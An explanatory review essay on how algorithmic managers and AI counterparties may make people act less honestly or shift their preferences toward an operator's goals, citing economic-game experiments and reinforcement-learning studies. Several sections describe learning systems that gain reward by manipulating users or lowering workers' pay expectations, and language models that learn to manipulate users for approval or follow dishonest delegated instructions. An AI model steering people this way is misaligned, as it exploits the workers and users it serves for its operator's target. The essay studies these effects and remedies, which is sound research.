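# How AI bosses and AI counterparties may corrupt the people who deal with them

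## What it means for an AI boss or counterparty to corrupt people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, monitoring, grading, paying, disciplining or dismissing people. A ride-hailing app, for example, offers a driver trips, sets the fares, logs whether the driver accepts, collects passengers' ratings, and can shut the driver's account if the ratings fall too far. Software now also acts as the counterparty in deals. A traveller whose suitcase came off the plane broken describes the damage to an airline's chatbot, which asks what the suitcase was worth and offers a settlement. The traveller answers $200, though the suitcase cost $80.

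The driver has an AI boss, meaning an AI system that holds some of a manager's power over a person. The traveller faces an AI counterparty, an AI system on the other side of a bargain, sale, claim or game. Each system has an operator, the firm or person who deploys it and gains when it meets its objective. One worry is that people behave worse with these systems than they would with a human in the same role. A second is that people's conduct, and perhaps their wishes, shift toward whatever the operator set the system up to achieve. Neither case above is enough to establish either effect, since the traveller might have told a human clerk the same lie.

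### Six roles

There is plenty of research on how people corrupt one another, but much less on how machines corrupt people. In 2021 Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reviewed the research on machines and sorted AI's possible influence into four roles: role model, advisor, partner and delegate.

An AI role model corrupts by example. A trader who watches algorithms manipulate a market may decide that this is how trading works and copy them. The reviewers thought machines were less dangerous than people as role models because adults, on balance, did not conform to machines the way they conform to each other. However, the experiments covered only matters without moral content, and children seemed more likely to conform. An AI advisor corrupts by recommending the dishonest course. The review cites a large experiment in which such advice reduced people's willingness to follow the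 rules equally, whether it came from an AI or a human, when they could profit by breaking them.

An AI partner joins in the wrongdoing, as when a student and a text generator produce a fake essay together. The evidence was so sparse that the reviewers called much of their own account speculation. They were more worried about AI as a delegate. Someone who hands pricing to an algorithm can profit from collusion without asking for it, never meets the customers who overpay, and can blame the software afterwards. The reviewers argued that delegating to AI combines most of the conditions under which people are known to misbehave: anonymity, distance from the victim and a low chance of detection.

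These verdicts predate the general use of chatbots, and researchers have since properly tested the delegate role. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. The share was about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, about 50% when they chose its training data, and about 15% when they only set a dial between accuracy and profit. Language models also carried out openly dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did.

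Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin proposed two further roles in *The corrupting influence of AI as a boss or Counterparty* (2023). They argue that an AI boss exerts coercive power over its employees. An AI counterparty has different perceptual abilities from a human one, which gives people an opportunity to behave differently toward it. They rationalise unethical behaviour toward it by telling themselves that it is not human. In both roles, the person typically has no choice about taking part.

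This lack of choice separates AI bosses and counterparties from the older roles. A person can ignore an advisor, turn down a partner, or do a job personally instead of delegating it. But the driver can escape the app only by giving up the income, and the traveller cannot ask for a clerk if the airline employs none. The 2021 review touched on obedience, alongside the classic finding that people follow orders from authority figures, but treated it as part of advice, although an advisor, unlike a boss, cannot cut anyone's pay.

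The counterparty also differs from the original four roles in who is wronged. In those roles, the machine encourages or helps a person to wrong somebody else, so a better-behaved machine would reduce the harm. With a counterparty, people wrong the machine itself, and making it kinder may not help or may even increase the harm. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that if rules oblige AI systems to cooperate with every individual user, exploiting them may become the norm. This is a forecast and still needs experimental support.

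One system can fill several of these roles at once. *The power to harm* (Gratch and Fast, 2022) describes AI assistants that interview and evaluate workers, set their pay and negotiate deals for a user, who can tell the assistant how to do these things. Such an assistant is a delegate to its operator and a boss or counterparty to everyone else. When an operator orders harsh treatment through software and feels fine about it, that is a case of delegation. Ashton and Franklin's two roles cover a separate matter, which is what happens to the driver or the traveller who deals with the software.

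### Two senses of corruption

Moral corruption here means more lying, cheating, exploitation or indifference to others than when people deal with a human in the same role. Drift toward the operator is a change in a person's behaviour or preferences that serves the system's objective and so its operator. Either can happen without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both sound like a machine making people worse.

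Suppose the traveller would have told a human clerk the true price. Then the lie is moral corruption, and the airline loses money because of it. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Cohn and colleagues showed in experiments that people tend to cheat about three times as much when they interact with a machine as with another human. That result doesn't suggest that people come to share the interests of whoever runs the machine, since they are stealing from the operator when the money is the operator's.

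A driver might give up free Sundays because the app's best offers come then, learn to greet every passenger warmly because warmth earns five stars, and after a year feel slightly ashamed of declining a trip. All of these changes benefit the operator. But the driver has lied to nobody and treats passengers better than before, so this drift involves no moral corruption and arguably some moral improvement.

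Sometimes the two coincide. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing algorithms with a profit objective that urged drivers to relocate to create artificial surge pricing. A driver who complies serves the operator and overcharges passengers at once.

Evidence of moral corruption and evidence of drift need to be kept separate. An experiment that catches people cheating a machine supports the claim of moral corruption, but it is either irrelevant to drift or slight evidence against it. A company's records may show drivers working exactly the hours that the system favours, which is what drift would look like, without showing whether the drivers are honest. The theories divide in the same way. Theories of drift concern what a system does to people in pursuit of a target, while theories of moral corruption concern why people act worse when a machine is their boss or counterparty.

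### Four reasons why behaviour may change

Suppose an operator wants more drivers on the road on Saturday nights, and a year after the app's redesign, more drivers are working then. Several quite different things could explain the increase.

The drivers' preferences may have changed, so that they now see working Saturdays as part of being a good driver and would continue even if the app and its bonuses disappeared. Or their beliefs may have changed. They may think, rightly or wrongly, that refusing trips on Saturday brings worse offers on Monday, and they would stay home if someone persuaded them otherwise. The incentives may have changed, so that Saturday trips pay more than they did. Or selection may have changed the average driver without changing any individual, because drivers who hate Saturday nights quit and people who don't mind them took their places.

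Any of the four causes can make behaviour drift, but only a change in what people want is a preference shift. The operator may not care which cause it was, since the cars are on the road either way. The difference matters a lot for the claim that AI corrupts people. A driver who responds to a bonus or a rumour still wants the same things and returns to the old behaviour when the bonus ends or the rumour dies, whereas a driver whose wants have changed takes the change along to the next job.

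Selection is the explanation observers most easily overlook, and it applies to counterparties as much as to bosses. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* notes that Cohn and colleagues also found that dishonest people prefer to interact with machines. If an insurer sees more inflated claims through its chatbot than over the telephone, the reason may therefore be that dishonest customers choose the chatbot, rather than that the chatbot makes customers less honest. Experiments can rule out selection by removing the choice. Köbis and colleagues ran their die-roll experiments with both compulsory and voluntary delegation, and honesty fell by about the same amount in each.

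*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) formally separates some of these reasons. It models people who choose AI agents to act for them in dealings with other people. Within any one interaction, each person's preferences stay fixed, and the AI changes only the available actions and hence the payoffs. In the model, the distribution of preferences across the population evolves over time, so a society can become more or less moral even though nobody's preferences change during an interaction.

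A machine penalty is the worse treatment that people give a partner because they believe it is an AI. Some people cared about fairness toward other people, and not at all toward software, before they ever dealt with an AI. They will treat an AI worse than a human, but they need not have changed, because their preference for fairness always depended on the partner.

### What good evidence needs

To show that an AI boss or counterparty corrupts people, a study needs a human comparison above all. Human managers also push people into cutting corners, and people lie to human clerks, so a rate of cheating under an AI is uninformative on its own. The 2021 review called for experiments that compare how much corruption AI induces with how much humans induce.

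Studies should use a real AI, or at least describe accurately what they use. If researchers run a fixed script, or have a colleague type the replies, and call it an AI, they learn how people respond to the label. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show what a working system does during a conversation or a shift. The particular system also matters, so a finding about one AI boss may not apply to another. Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan pointed to simulations in which an algorithm that reached human levels of cooperation in ordinary strategic games lied as much as possible in a collaborative cheating task.

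Studies should use real stakes, because questionnaire answers poorly predict what people do for money. How large the stakes must be depends on the behaviour, judging by the numbers for the individual tasks below. To detect a preference shift, researchers must measure people again after the machine has gone, preferably with a human partner. Without this later measurement, they can't distinguish a machine penalty from a lasting change in character. An effect of dealing with a machine that appears in later dealings with other people is called a spillover.

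*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) comes near this standard. In its main experiment, 2,905 people played five economic games for money, each against another participant whose decision sometimes came from ChatGPT. The decisions really were ChatGPT's, the players knew it, and a real person received the AI side's winnings. Players treated the AI's side worse than the human side in all five games. When they could not tell which they faced, they behaved as they did toward humans, so the worse treatment came from knowing that the AI was involved.

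Even this design has gaps. Players who knew about the AI stated their decisions for a human partner and an AI partner side by side, which may have prompted them to contrast the two. They got no feedback between games, and nobody measured their behaviour afterwards, so the study can establish a machine penalty but not a preference shift. It also used an early version of ChatGPT, far behind current models.

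### The standard tasks

Most of the controlled evidence comes from a handful of tasks that economists devised long before chatbots. Each isolates a different piece of conduct.

**Die-roll reporting** measures lying. A person rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the researcher pays according to the report. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat*, Zoe Rahwan explains that someone who rolls a two can get €2 honestly or up to €6 by lying. The delegation experiments of 2025 paid one US cent per point on each of ten rolls. In the classic version, the researcher can't tell whether a particular person lied, since some people do roll sixes, but can detect lying across a group. Among 600 honest people, about 100 should report a six, so if 180 do, some of them lied.

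Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled such experiments from 90 papers with more than 44,000 participants. They scaled the reports from −1 (least profitable) to +1 (most profitable), with 0 as the average if everyone tells the truth. The actual average was 0.234, which corresponds to an average report of about 4.1 on a six-sided die, where honesty would give 3.5 and unrestrained lying 6. On average, people forgo about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. Many who lie report a five rather than a six.

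Two of their other results help in interpreting experiments with machines. Average reports hardly changed as the potential gain from lying rose from a few cents to $50, so small payments are less of a weakness in this task than they seem. However, no die-roll study includes the risk of losing one's job, which is a different kind of stake. Behaviour also did not change when people made up to 60 reports in a row, so if honesty did decline over a long period under an AI boss, practice with the task would be an unlikely explanation. Köbis and colleagues cite work in which the task predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging, school misconduct and deceptive selling. This evidence is helpful because the field has had a run of fraud allegations and retractions.

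**The dictator game** measures how much people give when they gain nothing by giving. One player, the dictator, receives a sum, say $10, and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combines the results of more than a hundred of these experiments. About 64% of dictators give something, and the average gift is around 28% of the money. When the recipient is a machine, whether keeping the money hurts anyone depends on where the machine's share would go. If it would go to no one, a dictator who gives nothing has hurt nobody, and it would be odd to call that corruption.

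In **the ultimatum game**, a proposer offers a responder x out of 10. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets 10 − x and the responder gets x. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40% of the total on average and responders refuse 16% of offers. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any positive offer, and proposers who knew this would offer the minimum. Proposers offer a smaller percentage when the total is larger, so the size of the stakes affects the result here, unlike with dice.

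People making an offer in an ultimatum game consider both what is fair and whether a low offer will be refused. This makes a low offer to an AI hard to interpret. The proposer may care less about treating the AI's side fairly, or may just expect software to accept anything above zero. That expectation would not make the proposer less decent.

**The trust game** measures trust by how much one player sends and trustworthiness by how much the other returns. In the original version, as Johnson and Mislin describe it in *Cultures of Kindness*, both players start with $10. The sender passes along any amount x, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns any amount y of the tripled money. The sender ends with 10 − x + y, and the receiver with 10 + 3x − y. If the sender passes all $10, the receiver holds $40 and can either return $20, leaving both players with $20, or keep everything.

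*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 runs of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants and found that people send less when the counterpart is simulated. Average amounts sent ranged from 31% of the endowment in one study to 76% in another, and differences in experimental procedure accounted for about 40% of the variation in trust. An experiment on AI partners therefore needs its own human baseline rather than one taken from earlier studies.

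People who send less in a trust game may just expect less back. The receiver's move is more revealing because it comes last, so guesses about what the partner will do next cannot explain a lower return. In the version that Dvorak and colleagues used, both players start with 5 units, and the sender either keeps them or passes on 2, which become 6. The receiver can return anything from 0 to 6, and a return of 4 leaves both with 7. Receivers returned 2.55 units on average when a human had decided to trust them and 2.35 when ChatGPT had decided on a human's behalf. Players also reported less concern for equality when the AI decided for the other person, even though a human still collected the money.

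## Why a system built to meet a target may change the people it deals with

Economists usually take what people want as given and study how they go about getting it. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued that markets and workplaces also shape what people want. Preferences are endogenous when the institution an economist is studying partly produces them.

Bowles counts any lasting reason for a person's choices as a preference, including values and habits as well as tastes. A preference counts as changed if the new one also explains what people do in other settings, as when a driver takes new wants along to the next job.

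Some evidence about human employers comes close to passing this test. Bowles reviews work by Melvin Kohn and colleagues, who surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland. Men who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in raising their children. Independent-minded men may seek out independent jobs, so Kohn's team also followed people over time and found that jobs and values each influenced the other. Robert Karasek studied Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. In eight of nine subgroups, workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.

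In an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which Bowles also reviews, groups of five people decided how much to contribute to a common pot. For eight rounds, some groups played under special rules that made it in each person's interest to contribute, while others played under ordinary rules, where each person earns most by contributing nothing. Then everyone played seven rounds under the ordinary rules. Among the groups that could talk beforehand, people who had started under the special rules contributed less than the others and were guided less by fairness. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that people had got no practice in ethical reasoning under the special rules. If so, a scheme that pays people to behave well can leave them behaving worse after it ends.

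Employers also have a reason to shape what their workers want. No contract can fully specify how hard somebody will work, so an employer gains if workers believe in working hard, whereas a shopper has no need to care about a grocer's character. A long employment relationship gives the employer time to encourage that belief. Still, Bowles conceded that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic, and that nobody knew how long such traits last after people leave the setting that produced them.

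### Influence without intent

An employer may set out to instil a work ethic in workers, but a machine-learning system can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Anything that affects the reward is part of the program's environment. For a system that sets drivers' pay, this includes the drivers. Let aₜ be what the system does at trip t, θₜ the driver's state of mind, and r the reward. Over H trips, the system's objective is to maximise

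E[ Σ r(aₜ, θₜ) ], summed from t = 1 to t = H,

where E means the average over chance events, and the driver's next state of mind, θₜ₊₁, depends partly on aₜ. If H is 1, the driver's state of mind is a fixed fact. If H is larger, an action that earns less now may earn more overall, because it moves the driver into a state in which later trips are more profitable. The program needs no model of the driver's mind and no aim concerning it. It only has to try such an action occasionally and count the later reward in the action's favour.

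Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work this out for systems whose reward is the user's own reaction. They show that a recommender that learns from clicks over many steps in effect maximises

E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) ],

where s is the state of the world and R is the user's evaluation, made at each step by the user as he or she is at that moment. In their example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob hates the first one and scores it at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later one at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is always to convert Bob.

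They also prove a more general theorem for cases with two states of mind and a one-way switch between them. If the average long-run reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, every optimal policy causes the switch, provided the horizon is long enough. Their θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so the theorem predicts influence but doesn't specify that preferences will change.

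A recommender has to keep its users clicking, so their satisfaction matters to some degree. An AI boss may instead be rewarded for the operator's profit, in which case a driver's satisfaction matters only if it affects how the driver works.

### A driver and two trips

Suppose a platform earns 15 per trip before it pays the driver. The driver, whose normal minimum is 10, always accepts 10 but accepts 9 only half the time, perhaps on slow days. If the platform pays 10 for each of two trips, it keeps 5 per trip, or 10 in total.

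Suppose the platform instead offers 9 for the first trip. It keeps 6 if the driver accepts, which happens half the time, so it earns 3 on average. Suppose also that seeing the low offer lowers the driver's minimum to 7, whether or not the driver takes it. The platform then pays 7 for the second trip and keeps 8. A system that optimises one trip at a time offers 10 for the first trip, because that earns 5 rather than 3, while a system that optimises both trips together offers 9, because that earns an average total of 11 rather than 10.

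With two trips, the low offer is profitable if the driver's new minimum, m, satisfies 3 + (15 − m) > 10, so m must be below 8. With n later trips instead of one, the low offer costs the platform 2 once and saves it 10 − m on each later trip, so it is profitable whenever n(10 − m) > 2. Over 20 later trips, the driver's minimum needs to fall by only a little more than 0.10. The platform can therefore profit from even a slight influence on the driver when there are many later trips.

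The low offer might instead only annoy the driver and leave the minimum at 10. The platform would then earn 3 + 5 = 8, and a system that learns from results would go back to paying 10.

*Self-respecting worker in the precarious gig economy* (2019) models a similar problem for an ordinary employer. In the model, workers compare each job with a reference level that depends on their past wages. Higher pay now raises that level later, which costs the employer money. If the two sides fail to agree on a contract, the reference level is multiplied by a factor β. When β is below one, a spell without work lowers the reference level and makes the worker cheaper to hire.

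Suppose the platform's records show half of drivers accepting 9, and then every driver accepting 7. The drivers may have come to want less, but two other explanations fit these records equally well.

The drivers' beliefs may be all that changed. They may take the offer of 9 as a sign that rates have dropped everywhere, and accept 7 because they expect nothing better. If they learned that another app still paid 10, they would hold out for 10 again.

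Alternatively, the choosier drivers may have left. Suppose half the drivers always had a minimum of 10 and the other half a minimum of 7. Everyone accepts 10, but only the second group accepts 9. The first group quits, drivers with a minimum of 7 replace them, and everyone then accepts 7. The platform earns 3 and then 8 per trip, just as before, but no driver has changed.

Records that follow individual drivers would reveal this last case, because they would show no driver who refused 9 and later accepted 7. A researcher could separate changed wants from changed beliefs by telling the drivers the going rate and seeing what they accept from another firm. The platform has little need to find out which case is true, because it earns 11 in all three, so the system's training favours the low offer in each.

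Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, argue that when users seem happier with a recommender over time, its owner can't tell whether it has become better at serving them or has changed their preferences. They add that such changes are often unintended but still benefit the owner, mainly by making users more predictable.

### Do learning systems find the incentive?

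A program may have an incentive but never act on it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when programs act on such incentives. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data, for example by changing its users. The paper calls the incentive to cause such a shift hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training.

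In a test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its own future self. Cooperating lowered its reward by ½ immediately and raised it by 1 in the next round. The learner was set up to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added an outer program that periodically replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best. Cooperation now often took over, because learners that had cooperated earlier were scoring better when the program compared them. Even without the outer program, learners using a standard method called Q-learning kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

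They then simulated a news service in which showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. With the outer program, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, but the users' interests and the mix of users both changed faster. The first change corresponds to drivers who change, and the second to drivers who leave. The outer program sped up these changes only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that the incentive affects only fairly capable learners.

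*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy with the content they expect to see. A recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But when the researchers scored the same recommendations by the users' original preferences, the recommender that planned ahead got −0.08 and the other got 1.99.

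As a remedy, they proposed that an operator train a model on past interactions, use it to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender, and compare the result with a baseline, such as how preferences would develop under random recommendations. The operator could then penalise departures from the baseline during training. With this penalty, the planner's engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score measured by the original preferences rose to 6.21. So the simulated operator could remove most of the unwanted influence by accepting less engagement.

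Both studies simulated people who could be influenced, and the 2022 study used a setting deliberately chosen to reward manipulation. The results are good evidence that learning systems can exploit people whose preferences change, but not that real people's preferences change in this way.

### How far ahead deployed systems look

The argument assumes that the system counts rewards far enough into the future to gain from influencing people. The best-documented case is the dispatch system of the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022), it uses reinforcement learning to weigh expected future returns when it assigns trips, and DiDi made it the main method of dispatch in a major international market. In trials, it raised drivers' total income by over 1.3% compared with the existing method.

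However, the system counts only what happens within the driver's operating day when it estimates the value of a driver being at a given place and time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It therefore gives an assignment no credit for making a driver less demanding next month. Dispatching drivers is also a different task from setting their pay. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning at Lyft, but that system also matches drivers with riders.

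Pay is closer to the example of the two trips. *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) treats making offers to gig workers as a multi-step problem and models which offers they will accept. In tests, its approach improved on simpler rules by up to 20% where workers had preferences about location. These gains came from learning workers' preferences and fitting offers to them without overpaying, not from changing the workers.

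Strategies that take a long time to work are also hard for a system to learn. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a hypothetical music service whose most active listeners are fans of Band C, and where liking Band B leads people to like Band C. A system that maximises listening could therefore increase it by promoting Band B first. But if each recommendation shifts tastes only slightly, the system would have to connect a very long series of recommendations with a reward at the end.

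Short horizons can also be harmful. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which a short-sighted system uses because it raises clicks now, even though it erodes users' trust later. A far-sighted system avoids it, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Training on immediate approval can also go wrong. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Micah Carroll reports that language models trained to get a thumbs-up from users learned to manipulate them.

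A company may also add a longer horizon without meaning to. Managers who compare several versions of an app after six months and keep the most profitable do roughly what the outer program did in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. If one version happened to make drivers less demanding, the managers would tend to keep it, even if the software took only the current trip into account. This seems to me the more plausible route for today's platforms, but the public descriptions of DiDi's system don't show it happening.

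### Whether offers can change what workers want

The argument also assumes that what a system does can change what people want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that software that changes people's behaviour also changes their preferences as a side effect. Ashton and Franklin cite an experiment in which researchers secretly altered people's recorded answers to questions about their views. Many people then changed their views to match the false record.

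*The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (2010) gives more direct evidence about pay. Researchers assigned online workers to high or low pay for identical tasks and inferred from their work the lowest hourly wage each would accept. This was typically $1.56 in the high-pay group and $0.71 in the low-pay group. The result matches the pattern in the driver example, but the method assumes that each extra task takes the same effort. If later tasks are more tiring, the method underestimates the low-pay group's minimum. Some workers may also have been aiming to earn a fixed total. And workers who saw low pay may have concluded only that such tasks pay badly, which would be a change in belief.

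### Measuring a firm's power to move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of influence that requires no knowledge of a firm's objective or horizon. Let U be a group of people, z(u) what person u does now, and z(u, f) what u would do if the firm took action f, such as introducing a new pay formula. If F is the set of actions open to the firm, its performative power is

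P = sup E[ average over u in U of dist(z(u), z(u, f)) ], taken over all f in F,

where dist measures how different two outcomes are and sup means the largest value that any action can reach or approach. Suppose the outcome is weekly hours, and the most powerful change available to an app would shift three drivers' hours by 0, 2 and 7. The app's performative power over them is then 3 hours. A trial of any single action gives a lower bound, since some other action might move people further.

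Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can do nearly as well by learning from the data it already has as by steering people. In their market model, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, while competition and outside options reduce it. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. A driver with an equally good second app would respond to the offer of 9 by switching apps, so the platform would lose the trip without gaining a driver who accepts lower pay.

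*Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that performative power can be used either to assess what a platform could do or to quantify what it has done. But a platform can have high performative power without changing what people want, because incentives alone can greatly change their behavior.

### Which preferences should count

If a system does change what people want, it is unclear whether to judge the result by their old wants or their new ones. The driver's falling minimum is an easy case, because a driver who will now work for 7 would still rather have 10, so the low offer harms the driver by either standard. A driver who has come to feel ashamed of declining trips is a harder case, because that driver may now endorse a change they would once have resisted.

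Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find problems with all of them. If the system serves people's wants at each moment, it can gain by changing those wants. Judging everything by people's final wants gives it even more freedom to do so. Judging by their initial wants can lock people into those wants. For example, a chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that its user would otherwise have come to question. The most cautious answer permits only policies that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as having no system. In some of the paper's examples, only doing nothing qualifies.

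Other papers look at how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, such as those that follow careful thought about all the information, from changes an AI system should ignore. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, which in education might be a human tutor. For an AI boss, the natural baseline would be a human manager, but an operator would first need a reliable way to measure workers' preferences.

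### Human employers shape preferences too

A human manager can also make low opening offers to lower people's expectations. Bowles cites the psychologist Leon Festinger, who expected a worker promoted to foreman to adopt other foremen's opinions quite quickly, because giving orders all day would clash with the worker's old opinions. Since jobs change people anyway, an objection specific to AI bosses has to be that they change people more, or in a worse direction.

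A system built to meet a target may change the people it deals with partly because of its scale. Human managers have different habits and push their workers in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that ride-hailing platforms make tens of millions of matches a day. If one policy governs all of those matches, a small push in one direction affects everyone.

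Personal data could make each push more effective. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems which know a user's values, biases and emotional weaknesses could gradually shift the user's preferences in commercially valuable directions. This possible effect fits the result that personalisation increases performative power.

Software can also experiment constantly. A manager who makes a low offer to one driver learns very little from the response, but a platform can try different offers on thousands of drivers and keep whatever works, even if no one understands why it works. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the reward given to an AI system with an incomplete contract, because designers can't specify everything they want and so can't be sure what the system is optimising. An operator might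 therefore profit for years from the way its system has changed its drivers, without knowing that they have changed.

Human managers, however, have the advantage of personal contact. Studies that Bowles reviews found that personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people switch brands, and that people pick up their way of speaking from friends and competitors, not from teachers or radio announcers. If people acquire their attitudes to work in the same way, an app may be very good at changing when drivers work and which jobs they accept, but worse than a human boss at changing what they want.

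## Why people may act worse under or against a machine

An AI boss or counterparty may also affect people's conduct simply because it is not a person. A traveller might lie more readily to a chatbot than to a clerk, even if the chatbot follows a fixed script and cannot learn to steer anyone. Researchers have suggested several reasons for this kind of behaviour, and these lead to different predictions about whom people will mistreat and what would make them stop.

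### Coercion

*The corrupting influence of AI as a boss or Counterparty* bases its case against the AI boss on coercion. Human bosses also coerce people, so coercion alone doesn't explain why people would obey a machine more than a human with the same power over their pay. One possible reason is that people can't argue with a machine.

Suppose a delivery app tells a courier to leave medicine on doorsteps without ringing the bell, which the courier thinks is wrong. The courier would give up as much as 6 units of work to avoid doing this, and the penalty for refusing is the loss of 10 units. A human dispatcher who hears the courier's reasons backs down half the time, so the courier would lose only 5 units on average by refusing, and refuses. If the app penalises every refusal, the courier would lose all 10 units, and so obeys.

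People seem to expect machines to be less flexible than humans. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) asked 170 students whether humans or machines have more discretion, and most chose humans.

But control over pay is only part of a boss's power. Many people find it embarrassing to refuse a manager face to face, but few would be embarrassed to ignore a notification, so a human manager might get more obedience than an app that threatens the same penalty. A worker may also be able to satisfy an app without obeying it. If the app checks only the courier's location, the courier can ring the bell anyway. So coercion should make people more obedient to machines mainly where the system can detect disobedience and reliably punishes it.

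Obeying an AI boss is moral corruption when the order is harmful and the worker would have refused it from a human. Obeying a harmless order may serve the operator just as well, but it isn't corruption. The worker doesn't need to want anything new in either case.

### The hidden cost of control

Control can also make people less cooperative. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) paired a principal, who stands in for an employer, with an agent, who stands in for a worker. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chose how many points to give up, and the principal received twice that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free. A selfish agent would give nothing if free and only the minimum otherwise, so any minimum ought to help the principal.

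When the available minimum was 5, agents gave 25.1 points on average if the principal left them free, but only 12.2 if the principal imposed the minimum. When it was 10, they gave 23.0 if free and 17.5 if controlled. Only the minimum of 20 raised the average, from 17.4 to 25.4. Weak control therefore lost the principal more points through reduced goodwill than it gained by ruling out the lowest transfers. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

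It is unclear whether control by an algorithm signals distrust. A manager who starts checking one worker's hours has presumably formed an opinion of that worker, whereas logging every driver's location through an app implies no opinion of any particular driver. In a further treatment, Kosfeld and Falk imposed a minimum of 10 themselves, and agents gave more than when a principal had imposed the same minimum. If workers see an app's rules as part of the job rather than as someone's decision about them, an app might avoid much of the hidden cost of control.

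However, workers may reasonably blame whoever installed the app. Software that singles out certain drivers for extra checks could also seem as insulting as a suspicious manager. And workers still lose freedom even if they don't feel distrusted. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite research by Schlund and Zitek in which people viewed surveillance by algorithms more negatively than by humans. The hidden cost of control could therefore be smaller or larger under an AI boss, depending on whether workers mind the distrust or the restriction more. Researchers can test this by having either a human or an algorithm impose the same control.

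Workers who resent an app can't easily upset it, so they may take their resentment out on other people. Protte and Mir Djawadi also cite a study of a ride-hailing platform by Wang and colleagues, in which more intense algorithmic control led drivers to behave worse toward customers. This fits the argument, but the study compares more algorithmic control with less, not an algorithm with a human manager.

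The hidden cost of control works against drift because lost effort harms the operator. Giving less is also a mild moral corruption at most, since the agents who did so were less generous, not dishonest.

### Social image

People may act worse with a machine because they care what others think of them, and a machine doesn't think less of a liar. This argument has the best-developed theory behind it. Abeler and colleagues compared many explanations of why people forgo most of what they could gain by lying. Only two of their models passed every test, and in both, people want to be honest and also to be seen as honest.

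In one of the tests, people drew from an urn in which some draws paid more than others. When the researchers raised the share of high-paying draws from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. The lie was the same, but it was less suspicious when high-paying draws were common, so guilt alone can't explain the increase. In another test, people lied less when the researchers could see the true draw.

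In a simple version of the theory, a person lies if

g > c + s × p,

where g is the money gained by lying, c is a fixed cost in conscience, p is the probability that an observer would give to the report being a lie, and s is how much the person minds the suspicion. The product s × p is the social image cost. This version leaves out the suspicion that an honest report can also attract.

Suppose a customer would gain 4 units of benefit from a lie but feel 2 units of guilt. Lying to a human clerk would also cause 3 units of worry about looking dishonest. The guilt and worry add up to 5, which is more than the gain, so the customer tells the truth. With a machine, the worry falls to 1 unit, which might remain because someone could read the transcript later. The guilt and worry now add up to 3, so the customer lies.

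With the other numbers unchanged, only customers whose conscience cost is between 1 and 3 are honest with the human and lie to the machine. Customers with a lower conscience cost lie to both, and those with a higher one lie to neither. The customers in between have consciences no weaker than before, and they should be honest again with the next human clerk. In this model, then, a machine can cause moral corruption without any preference shift.

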